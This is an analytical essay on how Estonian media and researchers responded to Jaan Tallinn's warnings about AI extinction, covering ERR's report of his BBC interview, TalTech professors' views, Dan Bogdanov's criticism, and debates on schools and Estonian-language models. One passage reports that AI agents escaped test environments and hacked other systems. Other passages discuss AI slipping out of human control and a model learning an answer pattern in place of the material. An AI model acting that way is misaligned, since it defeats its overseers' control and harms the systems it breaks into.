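Nearly all the Estonian coverage found so far relays Tallinn's warning without questioning his evidence or interests or presenting someone else's view of the risk. Several Estonian researchers plainly see AI differently from Tallinn, but no statement found so far is clearly a reply to him, and no Estonian researcher's response to the pause letter has been found.

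The evidence is limited to five complete texts, one of them an English summary, and the headlines or opening passages of ten more, besides the business coverage of Tallinn's fortune. It shows how particular outlets and people handled the subject, but it is too little to generalize about the Estonian media as a whole.

### ERR's report of the BBC interview

Daily Baltic's English summary of 5 December 2026 links to an ERR article in Estonian, so the summary probably did not come from ERR News. Going by the link, ERR's headline was *Jaan Tallinn: tehisaru tuleb hoida inimese kontrolli all, muidu ähvardab väljasuremine* ("AI must be kept under human control, otherwise extinction threatens"). Tallinn was talking to the BBC, so the word *tehisaru* is ERR's choice and doesn't show which word he uses himself.

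The headline is also milder than the interview. It keeps Tallinn's condition that extinction threatens if people lose control of AI, but hardly anyone objects to keeping AI under human control, including the companies that train it. The headline omits his demand for a moratorium, which would cost those companies money.

Judging by the summary, the article itself kept nearly all the substance, including the moratorium, and disclosed his financial interest at once. The first sentence calls him a "major Anthropic investor" as well as a Skype co-founder, and a later one mentions DeepMind. The Brussels Times opened its coverage of the same interview by calling him a co-founder of Skype and of the Cambridge research centre, which makes him sound more like a detached scholar. But "major" is vague, and the summary does not mention that Anthropic had listed on the Nasdaq 16 days earlier or that his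 stake was worth billions of dollars.

The summary does include criticism from unnamed people. Some ask why the industry cannot regulate itself. Dina traces the other two criticisms, that large developers are protecting their lead and that dire predictions serve as advertising, to the BBC, so ERR very likely took them from there along with the rest. Much of the background also looks British, and nothing in the summary is clearly ERR's own reporting. The background includes a September summit convened by King Charles III, where Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and other developers agreed on ten principles for AI, and a warning from the head of MI6 that the risks could be catastrophic.

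These critics doubt the industry's motives but do not dispute the warning itself, which could be true even if companies profit from it. None of them discusses whether AI could escape control or whether anyone could enforce a moratorium.

No Estonian expert or official appears in the summary. The lack of an official is the more obvious gap, because Tallinn had said that no government on the planet understood what was coming, and an Estonian newsroom could have asked a minister to respond. The article came out on a Saturday, the same day as other outlets' versions, which may explain the omission, and Daily Baltic may have cut a local comment. On the available evidence, ERR relayed the warning competently and added the BBC's questions, but none of its own.

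### Headlines and descriptions

The business press, including Äripäev's radio programme, usually focuses on Tallinn's money. The September headline in Деловые ведомости comes closest to questioning him by contrasting his billions with his fears, but the outlet took the question from The Wall Street Journal. In December, Деловые ведомости relayed his "grim warning".

In Postimees on 18 February 2023, the computer scientist Jaak Vilo incorrectly called Tallinn one of DeepMind's founders in *Tehisintellekt on saanud järgmise vahevõidu* ("Artificial intelligence has won its next interim victory"). Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company, and Tallinn was an early investor who later joined the board. The difference matters because an investor with a board seat can only try to influence what the founders decide to build.

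Vilo mentioned Tallinn, along with University of Tartu graduates working at DeepMind and OpenAI, to show that Estonians had some part in the new technology. His worry was that Estonia's whole budget for higher education and research was a tiny fraction of what a few large companies were spending on AI. The article appeared about a month before the pause letter and does not discuss extinction, so it cannot count as a response to the letter or to warnings about extinction.

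One Estonian newsletter, written in English, relays and questions Tallinn's warning. In *12.1 Singularity Prepares For An IPO* (2026), silverjaanus presents Tallinn as an early Anthropic investor who wanted to steer the company and now wants to slow the AI race. The newsletter contrasts his position with the views of three Americans. The investor Bill Gurley thinks panic about safety helps established companies by bringing in rules that hold back their rivals. David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, fears a government seizing AI more than he fears AI itself. The investor Jason Calacanis calls the whole endeavour delusions of grandeur.

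According to the newsletter, Tallinn "now" says that his plan failed. He had already said so three years earlier, in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023).

The newsletter also compares the machine Tallinn fears, one that does what people command instead of what they meant, to the *kratt* of Estonian folklore. A kratt is a creature that a master builds from old junk and brings to life to work for him. It carries out commands literally and attacks its master when it runs out of work. The Estonian state named its own AI applications after the kratt.

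This fits only part of Tallinn's argument, because a kratt obeys until the work runs out, and he also fears a model that nobody manages to tame at all. The newsletter ends with the hope for a world full of strange and powerful minds. That hope is about what kind of future would be good, and Tallinn could share it while doubting that people would live to see it.

### What Estonian researchers have said

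Eduard Petlenkov and Juri Belikov, professors at Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech), gave Postimees the most direct reassurance. Kaido Einama interviewed them, apparently in August 2022, because they discuss a Google employee's recent claim that the company had built a machine that thinks for itself. Petlenkov said people were a little afraid of AI but had no reason to be, because it was just another tool. Belikov said the machine would not become independent any time soon. Both expected that it would take an enormous amount of time to develop AI that comes close to a human.

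Some of their arguments soon became outdated. Petlenkov described chatbots as choosing from predetermined answers, and he thought only quantum computers could supply the computing power for much more complex work. Six months later, Vilo described ChatGPT, which ran on conventional chips and could already write programs in dozens of languages. In April 2025, their TalTech colleague Sven Nõmm wrote in *Sven Nõmm* (2025) that chatbots' ability to mimic human skills had surpassed even the boldest expectations. This progress weakens a reassurance that depended on advanced AI being far away, though it doesn't prove that AI will escape control.

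Their account of how machines learn is closer to Tallinn's worry than their conclusion suggests. Petlenkov compared a model to a child taking a multiple-choice test in which the right answer is always A. The child can score full marks by learning the material or by noticing the pattern, and no one can tell which from the marks alone. He also said that a model trained on pictures of men in cities and women in forests may mistake a man in a forest for a woman. Belikov added that nobody knows exactly how a complex model reaches its result, and that the algorithms meant to explain it give slightly different answers.

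Alignment is difficult for much the same reason. The TalTech researchers treated the problem as a source of wrong answers and prejudice, while Tallinn treats it as a way people could lose control of AI altogether. Which view is more reasonable depends largely on how much the system can do without people, which in 2022 was very little.

Petlenkov also compared AI to an axe, which a person can use to build a house or to kill. Tallinn came closest to addressing this comparison in his English-language conversation with Hsu, though he was not responding to Petlenkov. He discussed AI that could keep itself running without people, which an axe cannot do. Tallinn and Petlenkov differ less on regulation. Petlenkov and Belikov wanted a serious public debate about regulation because they thought large companies would otherwise use AI for their own benefit. They also thought AI should not yet be allowed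 in life-critical fields where it could create danger.

In AI Eesti's *Tanel Tammet*, an interview on a company blog, Tammet, another TalTech professor, said that AI is "not a threat but an opportunity". Geenius published the Estonian version on 27 November 2025. The questions were about jobs, data and the Estonian language, not extinction, so quoting him as an opponent of Tallinn would be misleading.

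He expected AI to remain mainly an assistant, noting that self-driving cars were still not ready to replace drivers after more than 30 years of work. (Driverless taxis were by then carrying passengers in several American cities.) But he also said that AI's development was very unpredictable and that everything people can imagine today will eventually be possible. Those two beliefs leave little basis for ruling out superintelligence within a few years.

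The harshest criticism comes from Dan Bogdanov, a member of the Estonian Academy of Sciences who directs the information security institute at the company Cybernetica. On 28 September 2026 ERR headlined his view that talk of AI acting by itself serves stock-market interests. He thinks it also hides more mundane cyber and economic risks. ERR's introduction does not name Tallinn, and Bogdanov may have been thinking of the companies' own publicity, but the charge is relevant to Tallinn as a large shareholder in Anthropic. The same day, Деловые ведомости relayed the profile of Tallinn ahead of Anthropic's listing.

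Bogdanov's claim that AI breaking into computer systems by itself is a smokescreen looks weak, because by December 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. His claim about motives is harder to dismiss, since a company can use a real incident to advertise how powerful its product is.

Tallinn came closest to addressing his motives in 2023, when he said in English that he invested to displace money from careless investors. By then he had put more than 100 million dollars into over 100 startups. His remark explains why he bought the shares, but it doesn't address whether alarming talk about AI raises their price.

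### Schools, language and power

Much of the Estonian discussion in 2025 and 2026 was about living with AI. One subject was AI Leap (*TI-Hüpe*), a national programme that began giving upper-secondary pupils and their teachers AI tools in 2025. Tammet objected that it used OpenAI's technology, which sent pupils' data to American servers. He found it paradoxical that data protection rules allowed this but prohibited storing the same data in Estonia.

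Others asked what AI does to learning. The Estonian Human Development Report (inimareng.ee, 2026) described the focus on performance instead of mastery as a decades-old problem that AI has made more visible. A pupil can now hand in a good essay without having learned anything from writing it. Tammet asked in Postimees how clever AI is and how stupid it could make us (*Kui tark on tehisaru ja kui lolliks see meid teha võib?*, 2025). The TalTech language technologist Aivo Olev did not believe that AI would replace thinking and expected the opposite (*Keeletehnoloog Aivo Olev*, 2026).

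Indrek Seppo (2025) wondered which skills would help his daughter, who had recently started school, to succeed in twenty years. Tallinn's warning to the BBC was about the next few years. If Tallinn is right, Seppo's daughter might not live to finish school, and the choice of skills would hardly matter. Parents and teachers still have to plan for the possibility that he is wrong.

A different fear was that AI would serve Estonians badly in their own language. On 8 February 2025 the broadcaster ERR published a joint appeal for a social agreement on Estonian-language AI, *Ühispöördumine. Vajame eestikeelne tehisaru jaoks ühiskondlikku kokkulepet*. The TalTech library's catalogue links it with three universities, the Institute of the Estonian Language, the Estonian Literary Museum and the National Library. The same day, Novaator published an interview with Tammet under a headline about "stupid"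 AI driving Estonians into a foreign cultural space.

He said in the November interview that if a model answers better in English, people will ask in English for convenience and gradually come to think and communicate in English too. He said the main obstacle was legal, because it was unclear whether developers could use the existing collections of Estonian text for training.

Marek Tamm and Kruusmaa (2025) wrote in *Kuidas tagada eestikeelne ja -meelne tehisaru?* that few questions matter more for the Estonian language and culture today than how to ensure that Estonians can use their language and feel at home in a world full of AI. They wrote that the first requirement is models adapted to Estonian.

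The debate also dealt with control, but usually control by some people over others. Tammet worried that the world depended on a few companies with data centres in America or China, and wanted Estonia to have its own computing power and develop its own models. *Inimloomad tööstusliku fašismi kiirteel* (2026) ("Human animals on the motorway of industrial fascism"), in the cultural monthly Müürileht, attacked a small group's growing control over everyone else's lives. Tallinn fears that nobody will be in control, in which case it would matter little whether the servers were in Estonia or America.

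The two agendas could collide over training. Taken literally, the moratorium Tallinn described to the BBC would stop Estonians from adapting models to their language. His 2023 proposal to forbid models that needed more than 10^25 operations would not. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (the words or pieces of words it trains on). Suppose researchers took an existing model with 8 billion parameters and trained it further on 10 billion tokens of Estonian:

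6 × (8 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^9) = 4.8 × 10^20 operations

That is about 1/20,000 of the limit, so Estonia could support a cap on the largest training runs and still pay for models that handle its language well.
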